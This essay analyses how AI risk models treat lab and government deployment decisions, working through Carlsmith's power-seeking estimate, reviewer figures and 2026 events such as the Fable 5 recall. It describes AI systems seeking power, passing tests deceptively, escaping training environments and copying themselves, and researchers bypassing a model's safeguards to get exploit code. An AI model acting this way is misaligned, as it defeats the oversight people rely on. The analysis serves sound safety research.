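# How published AI risk models represent the choices of labs and governments

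## The three ways a choice can enter a risk model

An AI risk model is a structured account of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, usually with an estimate of how likely the harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Companies and regulators can use the result to compare dangers, find the step where a safeguard would help most, or check a system against a limit on tolerable risk.

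Several steps in a risk model of advanced AI are decisions by people, whereas many steps in a nuclear reactor model are equipment failures. A company decides whether to release a system or keep it back for more testing, a government decides whether to pass a law, and two rivals decide whether to race or agree to slow down. A modeller can represent each decision in three main ways: give it a probability, follow each possible choice separately, or leave it open for somebody to make. Published models differ considerably in how they do this, from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram to the scenarios AI 2027 and AI 2040. There is no settled convention. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI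 risk.

### Nodes, gates and branches

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that B happens. If it rains on 30 days in 100 and the trains run late on 12 of those 30, the probability of a late train given rain is 40%. Two events are independent when learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. To make a premise-based estimate, the modeller splits an argument into steps, gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones having happened, and multiplies these probabilities.

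Many models are diagrams. A chance node is a point in the diagram whose outcome is uncertain and has a probability. It can represent a fact of nature or somebody's choice. A Bayesian network consists of chance nodes connected by arrows, and the probability at each node depends on the nodes that point to it. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the events that could produce it. All the events under an AND gate must happen for the event above to happen, but one is enough under an OR gate. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. This event is above an AND gate, so it requires both convincing fake media and a failure of human overseers to detect the fakes.

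An event tree instead runs forward from a starting event and splits at each question along the route, such as whether existing defences detect the attack. Each split is a branch, meaning that the author follows each outcome separately and may also say how likely it is. Written scenarios can branch the same way without a diagram.

An actor in the model, or the person using it, picks the value of a decision node, and the modeller supplies probabilities for everything else. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes influence diagrams as Bayesian networks with decision nodes added. The version in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) also has utility nodes, which score outcomes by how much the chooser wants them. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision node marks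 something the chooser knows at the moment of choosing.

The last term, intervention, means setting a variable from outside and overriding whatever normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas knob and the igniter. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, that person sets the flame without using either. The flame still determines how the meat cooks, but it no longer indicates how the knob is set.

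### An invented lab with one system to deploy

This example uses a hypothetical lab and numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The lab has built an AI system that is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The lab can deploy the system (move it from testing into real-world use) or hold it back. Holding back a dangerous system still leaves a small risk, because the system might do harm from inside the lab or someone might steal it.

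| | Dangerous system | Fairly safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this kind of system | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the lab deploys it | 40% | 80% |
| Probability of catastrophe after deployment | 18% | 2% |
| Probability of catastrophe after holding back | 2% | 0% |

Take the choice as a chance node first. The modeller multiplies along each route and adds up the results:

- dangerous and deployed: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.18 = 3.6%
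- dangerous and held back: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.6%
- fairly safe and deployed: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.8%
- fairly safe and held back: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0%

A total risk of 5% is a forecast. It is useful to someone who wants to know how worried to be and has no say in what the lab does.

A modeller who treats the choice as a branch can leave out the 40% and the 80% and calculate the risk under each option. If a government orders the lab to deploy whatever it has built, the risk is 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 2% = 10%. If the government orders it to hold back, the risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0% = 1%. These figures give the risk under each action but not how likely each action is. A legislator considering a ban on deployment needs both the branch figure and the forecast. The ban would cut risk from the forecast 5% to 1%, a reduction of four percentage points rather than the nine between the two branches, because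 the lab would sometimes have held back anyway.

To use a decision node, the modeller has to state what the lab wants. Let G be the lab's gain from deploying and L its loss if a catastrophe happens, and suppose that the lab cannot tell which kind of system it has. On average, deploying is worth G − 0.10L to the lab and holding back is worth −0.01L, so the lab deploys when G is greater than 0.09L. This gives a rule for the lab's choice, but no overall risk figure until someone supplies values for G and L. The risk is then 10% if G is above the threshold and 1% if it is below, and never the forecast's 5%.

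If the model also has an arrow from the system's danger to the decision, the lab knows how dangerous its system is before it chooses. It then deploys a dangerous system only if its gain exceeds 16% of the loss (18% minus 2%), and a fairly safe one if its gain exceeds 2% of the loss. A lab whose gain lies between those values deploys the fairly safe systems and holds back the dangerous ones, and total risk comes to 2%. The 40% and 80% in the table could represent a lab with unclear test results, or a modeller who is unsure what the lab values.

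### Seeing a lab deploy and making it deploy

Suppose a newspaper reports that the lab has deployed its system, and nobody outside knows which kind it is. The risk is then 7.3%, rather than the 10% under a government order.

The lab deploys 60% of the time overall (half of 40% plus half of 80%). The probability of both deployment and catastrophe is 3.6% + 0.8% = 4.4%, and dividing this by 60% gives a 7.3% risk of catastrophe given that the lab chooses to deploy. This is lower than 10% because the lab reacts to danger, so only a third of the systems it chooses to deploy are dangerous, compared with half of all its systems. Given that the lab chooses to hold back, the risk is 1.5%, higher than the 1% when the order to hold back comes from outside, because three quarters of the systems it chooses to hold back are dangerous.

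Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, explain the same gap with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. To calculate the effect of turning it on, they delete the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, fix the sprinkler at "on" and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. The branch figures above come from the same operation, with the arrow from danger to deployment removed. In their medical example, which is closer to the lab's situation, a patient takes a drug and vomits, and the cause may be the drug or the illness the doctor prescribed it for. Records of what labs did and what happened next would be ambiguous in the same way, because the danger that made a lab cautious can also cause the harm.

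A lab's own board should treat its decision to deploy as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Cheryl, who on some days has an undetectable potassium deficiency that makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 65% given that she has eaten a banana, but 26% if she eats one as an intervention, the same as if she abstains. Under causal decision theory, as the encyclopedia describes it, she should use the intervention figures when she decides. A board with no test results should likewise put the risk of deploying at 10%, and should not lower that estimate because labs that deploy tend to have safer systems.

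A modeller can also leave out the link between danger and choice by accident. If the model uses only the lab's average deployment rate of 60%, as though the rate were the same for both kinds of system, total risk comes out as 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%, when the correct figure is 5%. The same shortcut can also underestimate risk. If dangerous systems were the most profitable, and the lab deployed 80% of them and 40% of the safe ones, the average rate would still be 60% and the shortcut would still give 6.4%, but the true risk would be 7.8%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this assumption.

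The problem has a government precedent in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, which used a large event tree. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a National Academies expert committee objected that the tree treated both terrorists' and defenders' decisions as random events. The probability of a terrorist decision did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. One of the committee's remedies was to turn each terrorist decision into a decision node, at which the attacker picks the option with the greatest expected damage. Another was a three-stage model in which the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses, and the government limits the damage with what it has. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

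That remedy only partly applies to AI labs. The committee could assume that al-Qaeda wanted roughly what the United States wanted to avoid, which gave the decision node a clear goal. A lab does not want a catastrophe, so the modeller has to estimate or guess what it does want and how it weighs a commercial lead against a small chance of disaster. If the modeller gets the goal wrong, a decision node may well be worse than assigning the choice a probability.

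### Four questions to put to every model

A node labeled "deployment" may represent the choice of one company, of whichever company is ahead, or of every company in the world. The difference matters because if each of ten labs independently holds back with probability 90%, the probability that all ten hold back is only about 35%. The choice also depends on who bears the loss. A lab that counts a tenth of society's loss as its own will deploy once its gain exceeds 0.9% of what society stands to lose.

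A choice in a risk model can be fixed, or it can respond to evidence of danger. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm meets this definition if it would change its prices when its customers became more sensitive to price. A lab modelled as having a fixed 40% chance of deploying a dangerous system does not, because that chance stays the same however harmful deployment would be. Suppose that a new safeguard cuts the risk from deploying a dangerous system from 18% to 6%. With the lab's behaviour fixed, total risk falls from 5% to 2.6%. A real lab would probably deploy more readily with the safeguard in place, and if it deployed dangerous systems 80% of the time, total risk would fall only to 3.4%. The paper therefore distinguishes interventions that agents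 know about before they settle on a policy from those that come afterwards, when the agents can no longer adapt.

A lab's choice can also depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a competitor will deploy if the lab does not, so the risk after holding back is 6% rather than 1%. The lab's threshold then drops from 9% of the loss to 4%, although its own system is no safer than before. If the competitor reasons the same way, each choice depends on the other. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent this directly because its arrows may not form a loop. The modeller can either split the model into time steps or look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither lab would gain by changing only its own.

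The three kinds of model differ in how easily a reader can change a choice. In an influence diagram, a reader can change only the choices that the modeller drew as decision nodes. In a network whose arrows represent causes, a reader can also work out the effect of an action that the modeller did not plan for, as Galles and Pearl point out. Changing a number in a chain of multiplied probabilities can give the wrong answer, although it looks easier than using either of the other two. Suppose a modeller estimates a 60% probability of deployment and a 7.3% probability of catastrophe given deployment. To find the risk under compulsory deployment, a reader might raise the 60% to 100% and get 7.3%. The correct answer in this example is 10%, because the modeller's 7.3% applies only to systems that a cautious lab chose to release.

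## Carlsmith's six premises and the decision to deploy

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is probably the best-known premise-based estimate of AI risk. It estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to see what it could do with more power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves but doesn't meet the last condition, because it models only the game.

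The danger is misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because something is wrong with its objectives. Carlsmith compares this to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
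|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
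| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Low-end and high-end values for the premises give totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed salient. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

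### Four premises share the choice

The usual way for premise 4 to come true requires somebody to deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith spreads labs' choice to deploy despite the risk over premises 2 to 5 instead of giving it a premise of its own.

Premise 2 is mostly a claim about technology rather than about what labs want. In Carlsmith's usage, if people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the only cheap material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Carlsmith assigns the premise 80%, and the remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that companies can automate valuable work without planning, strategically aware systems. Very little of it represents companies that could profit from an APS system and decline to build one. The report's introduction refers to incentives to "build and deploy" these systems,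 but the final chapter, which assigns the 80%, refers only to incentives to "build" them.

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that is still "superficially attractive to deploy". The safe system has to be "practically" aligned, meaning that it would not seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, whatever it might do in others. The premise depends partly on the lab's choices, because how attractive a doubtful system looks depends on how much lawsuits, regulators and public anger would hurt the lab, and on how much the lab wants to beat a rival. Carlsmith gives the premise a 40% probability after weighing all of these alongside purely technical questions, such as whether training can remove most tendencies to seek power.

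Premise 4 comes closest to describing how developers and governments behave. Its 65% probability accounts for the chance that they respond inadequately to early failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, and that careful developers follow careless ones to avoid being left behind. But it also depends on technical matters, such as whether the systems plan far enough ahead to do a trillion dollars of damage.

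At premise 5, the world has another chance to stop the problem. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is far short of the disempowerment of everyone, and a disaster on that scale might lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. Carlsmith estimates a 40% probability that the problem would still grow to that point.

### How a lab comes to release a dangerous system

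The report has a chapter on why anyone would deploy an AI that will end up seeking power. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it influences the real world outside testing, even if it does so through people who follow its instructions. A lab may give a system this influence gradually, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3, but Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment.

It also treats the lab as a single decision-maker who can deploy the system, test it further, retrain it or scrap the project. By assumption, the system is misaligned and will seek power once deployed, but the decision-maker may not know this.

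The decision depends on a belief and on two sets of costs and benefits. The belief is the probability the lab gives to the system being misaligned. It depends on how hard the lab has looked, how good its tests are, what has gone wrong before and whether the system is deceiving its testers. One set of costs and benefits applies if the system is aligned, the other if it isn't. In the report's flow chart, which Carlsmith calls a toy model, the lab weights each set by its probability, adds the two and compares the result with its alternatives. In symbols that Carlsmith does not use, let *q* be the lab's probability of misalignment, *A* the value it places on releasing an aligned system, *M* the value it places on releasing a misaligned one and *W* the value of its best alternative. It deploys when

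(1 − *q*)*A* + *qM* > *W*.

*M* need not be negative, because a misaligned system can earn money or help cure a disease before it misbehaves, and the lab may expect to contain any failure. The lab has to weigh this against the commercial cost of an unreliable product, legal penalties, danger to its own people and their families, and, if it is altruistic, harm to everyone else.

Suppose that a lab puts *A* at 10, *M* at −40 and *W* at 2. It deploys if it thinks the chance of misalignment, *q*, is below 16%. If the system is misaligned, a perfect test would raise *q* to 100% and stop the release, but a poor test or a deceptive system could lower *q* to 10%, and the lab would then release the system by mistake. A second lab, with the same *A* and *W*, correctly sees a serious danger and puts *q* at 50%, but it puts *M* at only −5 because it expects other people to bear most of the loss. It also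 deploys, because half of 10 minus half of 5 is 2.5, which is more than *W*. Better tests would stop the first lab, but stopping the second might require a liability law or a regulator.

The second lab illustrates Carlsmith's point about externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Carbon emissions are the obvious comparison, although a power-seeking AI could also quickly hurt the people who released it. Carlsmith replies that a single release may add little to the total risk, so many actors can each take a small gamble and together cause a catastrophe. Danger to themselves doesn't always deter people either, since some have knowingly risked death for power, glory and scientific discovery.

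Competition mainly affects *W*, because waiting is worth less if it means coming second. A lab that would have spent another year on safety therefore releases early, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. Drug companies also gain from being first, but Carlsmith points out that they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have kept minimum standards fairly high.

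A model with a single decision-maker becomes less useful once many organisations can build APS systems. Some will be overconfident, some will care less about other people, and some will operate where no regulator can reach them. Developers who spend less on alignment may also improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the strongest AI. Carlsmith allows that more responsible developers may also have more money and talent, which would make this outcome less likely.

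Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that is obviously useless, so the systems to worry about are those that do very well in testing. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, an election or a war, somebody will want to use the chimpanzees outside the laboratory, even knowing that they would take power if they could. An AI can increase the temptation to deploy it by behaving well on purpose. If it has long-term goals and understands that deployment would give it more influence, it has a reason to pass every test, including the tests for deception.

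### Aircraft and carbon

Carlsmith opens the deployment chapter with reasons to expect caution. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would not fly, so there would not be endless crashes. Similarly, if robot cleaners tended to kill the family cat, companies would struggle to sell them. Mistakes are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost roughly $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

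Societies have also given up or limited technologies that work. Accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Fewer states have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950, and human cloning has stayed off limits mainly for ethical reasons. A frightening AI failure might lead to restrictions that would seem politically impossible beforehand.

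Climate change is the main analogy on the other side. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached high levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, emissions were still a growing problem. There were many emitters, some of them denied the evidence, and most of the harm fell on others.

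Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings about AI could fail in the same way. Attention to a problem may not produce a solution, and a superficial fix can hide the problem. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would be detected. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail. People could then mistake the lack of warning shots for success. Even when every responsible developer knows the danger, others may carry on.

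Carlsmith concedes that AI harms could be more immediate than climate harms and easier to trace to whoever caused them. The aircraft analogy depends on these features, since a crash is public and investigators can usually find the cause. They matter less if an AI system hides its failures. Unlike an airliner, a deceptive AI would perform better when it was being tested. The choice between the two analogies therefore depends partly on whether dangerous systems fail early and visibly, which is a technical question, and only partly on how responsible labs are. Carlsmith assigns 65% to premise 4, which favors the climate analogy without ruling out the aircraft one.

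### What the single numbers leave out

The chapter on deployment describes a decision that responds to tests, penalties and rivals. The final calculation turns all of this into chance nodes with fixed probabilities, though a reader can change them. If the other premises stay the same, the total of 5.1% falls to 2.4% when premise 4 has a probability of 30% and rises to 7.9% when it is certain. Carlsmith's later figure is more than 10%, so greater pessimism about premise 4 may have contributed to the revision, but something else must have changed as well.

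As with the invented lab, the 7.9% from raising premise 4 to 100% probably overstates the risk if labs had to deploy everything they built. Premise 5's 40% describes worlds in which people often ignored warnings. Raising premise 4 adds worlds in which people would have heeded them and would probably be better at stopping a disaster. If the chance of losing control in those added worlds were 20% instead of 40%, the total would be 6.5%. The 2.4% from lowering premise 4 to 30% could be too low. If a treaty lowered it by restraining only the careful developers, the remaining disasters would come from the careless ones, and if 60% of those disasters got out of hand, the total would be 3.6%.

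One piece of evidence can also bear on several premises. A reader who decides that labs are more cautious than Carlsmith thought might lower premise 4 from 65% to 50%, which brings the total to 4.0%. But cautious labs would also find doubtful systems less attractive and act faster after an accident. If the reader lowers premises 3 and 5 to 30% as well, the total is 2.2%. A reader can multiply the six numbers without noticing that these two should also change. Carlsmith does warn that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

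Two people can also agree on 65% but disagree about why labs would deploy a dangerous system, and so about which policies would help. Someone who expects labs to be fooled by their own tests should favor funding work on detecting deception, while someone who expects labs to see the danger and deploy anyway should favor liability or licensing. Carlsmith expressly leaves aside which interventions would lower the risk, so this is not a failure by the report's own standard, but it limits what others can do with the estimate.

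Shorter versions of the argument make the decision to deploy even less visible. An appendix to the report has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), misaligned but attractive ones are much easier to build than aligned ones (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%, but the 20% now covers the release, the early damage, the response and the final outcome. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in four steps: preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. None of them concerns incentives or deployment. The decision appears only in the discussion of the evidence, where Hadshar notes that flawed goals would have to be subtle enough for people to use the systems in high-stakes settings anyway. The omission makes sense in a review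 of the technical evidence, but a reader who met the argument only in this form could conclude that catastrophe follows from the properties of the machines.

### Strong models that stayed inside the labs

By late 2026, these premises could be compared with some real conduct. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop.

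Carlsmith's first two premises also look much less doubtful than they did in 2021. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these unreleased models for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. If premises 1 and 2 are treated as certain and Carlsmith's other numbers are kept, the total is 9.9%. A change to premise 4 then moves the total by more percentage points. The total is 4.6% if premise 4 has a probability of 30% and 15.2% if it is certain.

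The withheld models seem to support the aircraft analogy. The labs tested their systems, disliked the results and did not sell them. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. Both had strong commercial reasons to do otherwise.

This evidence is limited. The sources are anonymous, the debates were unresolved, and several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The report also covers just two companies, whereas premise 4 requires only that some developer releases a dangerous system. Restraint by two leading labs is weak evidence of how the least careful lab with similar technology would act, and that lab matters a great deal on Carlsmith's account.

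The labs also had the option of keeping the model and using it themselves, which Carlsmith does not include among the alternatives to deployment. A company can get research out of a model it never sells, so it loses less by holding the model back than by scrapping the project. This raises *W* in the notation above and makes a public release less likely, for reasons that have little to do with how much the lab fears misalignment, but the dangerous system keeps running.

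Whether internal use counts as deployment depends on what the model does. Carlsmith's definition requires real-world influence, but not customers. A model that researchers run only to look for dangerous behaviour is still in testing. Once staff rely on its code or act on its research, it has influence through them, which the definition explicitly allows for. By this standard, a model that produces published mathematics has left the testing stage, at least in a modest way, and one that helped build its own successor would have left it in a more worrying way. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic told Mills.

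A system can also get out without anyone's permission. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system escapes a training environment and gains influence outside it. This can happen even if releasing the system never looked attractive. In that case, premise 3 may be false, and a resulting catastrophe would fall outside the six premises. Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for such cases, which may be too little if the strongest models mostly stay inside companies.

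The news that labs are withholding models therefore doesn't clearly justify a lower probability for premise 4. A reader who equates deployment with public release could reasonably lower it, but under Carlsmith's own definition the estimate depends on how widely staff use the models, what the models can access and who checks their work. Internal use offers some protection because it exposes a model to fewer people and situations than a public launch, though those people may include the ones building the next system.

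### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government overrode a lab's decision to deploy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government imposed export controls.

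The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a different sense of the word from Carlsmith's.

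The episode shows that a government may force a leading lab to recall a popular product. It also bears on how quickly a state can act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The episode was not a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense, because the government feared that people would misuse the model for hacking, and nobody alleged that the model was seeking power.

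The case is weaker evidence that governments will intervene against the right systems. Anthropic tested other models, including several less capable ones, and reported that they could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. If the finding is right, the government halted a release that had added little to the danger, and such a veto lowers the probability of premise 4 by less than its speed would suggest.

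A state veto could bear on several of Carlsmith's premises. The prospect of a recall affects premise 3, because it lowers the expected profit from a doubtful system and so makes deployment less attractive. A veto before release bears on premise 4, as does a recall before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. A later recall bears on premise 5. The order against Anthropic was a recall. With OpenAI, the government stepped in at an earlier stage. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked the company to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

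Recalling a model works better against misuse than against power-seeking. Cutting off customers stops them from misusing the model, but it doesn't stop a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, which is Carlsmith's example of a failure that would be hard to correct. An order like the June directive also might not end internal use. As Anthropic described it, the directive applied to foreign nationals, so it did not itself bar the company's American staff from using the models.

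To represent the veto as a decision node, a modeller would need to know the government's aims and which models it reviews. Neither was public in 2026. The June executive order on AI states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up involuntary pre-approval in practice, citing Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use new models, although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish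 it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

Because the rule is unknown, a modeller can only guess how often the government's veto would work, and the result depends heavily on which developers it binds. If the veto covered every developer in the world and stopped half of the disasters that premise 4 describes, premise 4 would fall to 32.5% and Carlsmith's original total to 2.6%. If the danger instead came equally and independently from developers inside and outside the government's reach, halving the risk from those inside would lower premise 4 only to about 53% and the total to 4.2%.

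## How reviewers and forecasters re-estimated Carlsmith's premises

At least 33 people besides Carlsmith have estimated probabilities for some or all of the six premises. Twelve were researchers and philosophers who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, and 21 were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their overall probabilities range from almost zero to more than 77%. Two forecasters with the same overall probability may still expect very different behaviour from labs and governments.

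### The reviewers' numbers

In its standard questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities rather than words such as "plausible". The table gives eleven reviewers' figures for the premises that depend most on human choices. The last column is the product of each reviewer's own figures, with premise 1 (that APS systems become feasible by 2070) set to 100% to remove disagreement about when the technology arrives.

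| Reviewer | 2. Strong incentives to build | 3. Unsafe but attractive systems much easier to build | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | Total as given | Total if premise 1 is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | over 77% | 81% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% | 57% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% | 15% |
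| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% | 14% |
| *Carlsmith* | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% | 17% |
| Anonymous | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

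Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, so the last column uses 100% for it. Kokotajlo estimated his 65% total directly, but his probabilities for the separate premises multiply to only 44%. The twelfth reviewer, also anonymous, gave mostly upper and lower bounds for the premises, and a total below 0.001%.

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both reach a total of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gives APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but thinks enormous damage is almost certain if people are tempted to deploy misaligned ones. The anonymous reviewer puts feasibility at 90% and damage under the same condition at 10%, expecting early warnings to lead to corrections in time. This reviewer also rejects Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. If we assume that APS systems become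 feasible, Wallace's total is about seven times the anonymous reviewer's. Comparing the totals on that assumption is more useful in 2026, although a reviewer who expected a long wait might also change their estimates for the later premises if the systems came early.

Aschenbrenner gives the same estimates as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4 but arrives at a tenth of the overall risk. The difference comes from longer timelines (a factor of 2.6), a better chance of stopping the problem at premise 5 (a factor of 2), and doubt that disempowerment would be a catastrophe (a factor of 1.9). Only the premise 5 factor depends much on how people respond, and even there Aschenbrenner relies partly on technical help from other AI systems, alongside cybersecurity and control of computing power.

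Garfinkel and Thorstad disagree with Carlsmith mostly about the AI systems themselves. Garfinkel thinks it may be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Thorstad wants a better argument that capable systems would seek power at all, and gives premise 3 a 0.1% probability. Anyone who shares Thorstad's view therefore has little need for a theory of how labs behave.

Nanda thinks Carlsmith's cost-benefit account of the decision to deploy gives too little weight to biases, and would make warning shots a separate premise. This seems a clear improvement, because premise 4 combines the chance that no useful warning comes with the chance that one comes and people ignore it. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario AI 2027, thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. The twelfth reviewer suggests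 that human misuse of AI could provide the warnings. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a response to roughly this kind of warning.

### Soares and the incompetent response

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed account of how people would fail. Soares differs most from Carlsmith on premises 3 and 5.

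Soares expects the last stage of AI development to be full of bad decisions. In one example, a lab sees its system drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer appear, although critics warn that this removes only the visible signs. In another, the employees who notice the misalignment have too little standing to stop the project. In a third, a state has a copy of the code and is already using it recklessly, so the original team decides that deploying its own system is less risky.

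These examples change what premise 3 requires. Soares's 90% on the premise is largely a judgment about how people will behave, even though the premise sounds technical. He thinks an unsafe system need not look very good for a lab to deploy it, because the people in charge will feel cornered and talk themselves into it. He also thinks alignment need not be extraordinarily hard, as long as it takes longer than the time between one team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He thinks civilisation is incapable of the coordination needed to extend that time.

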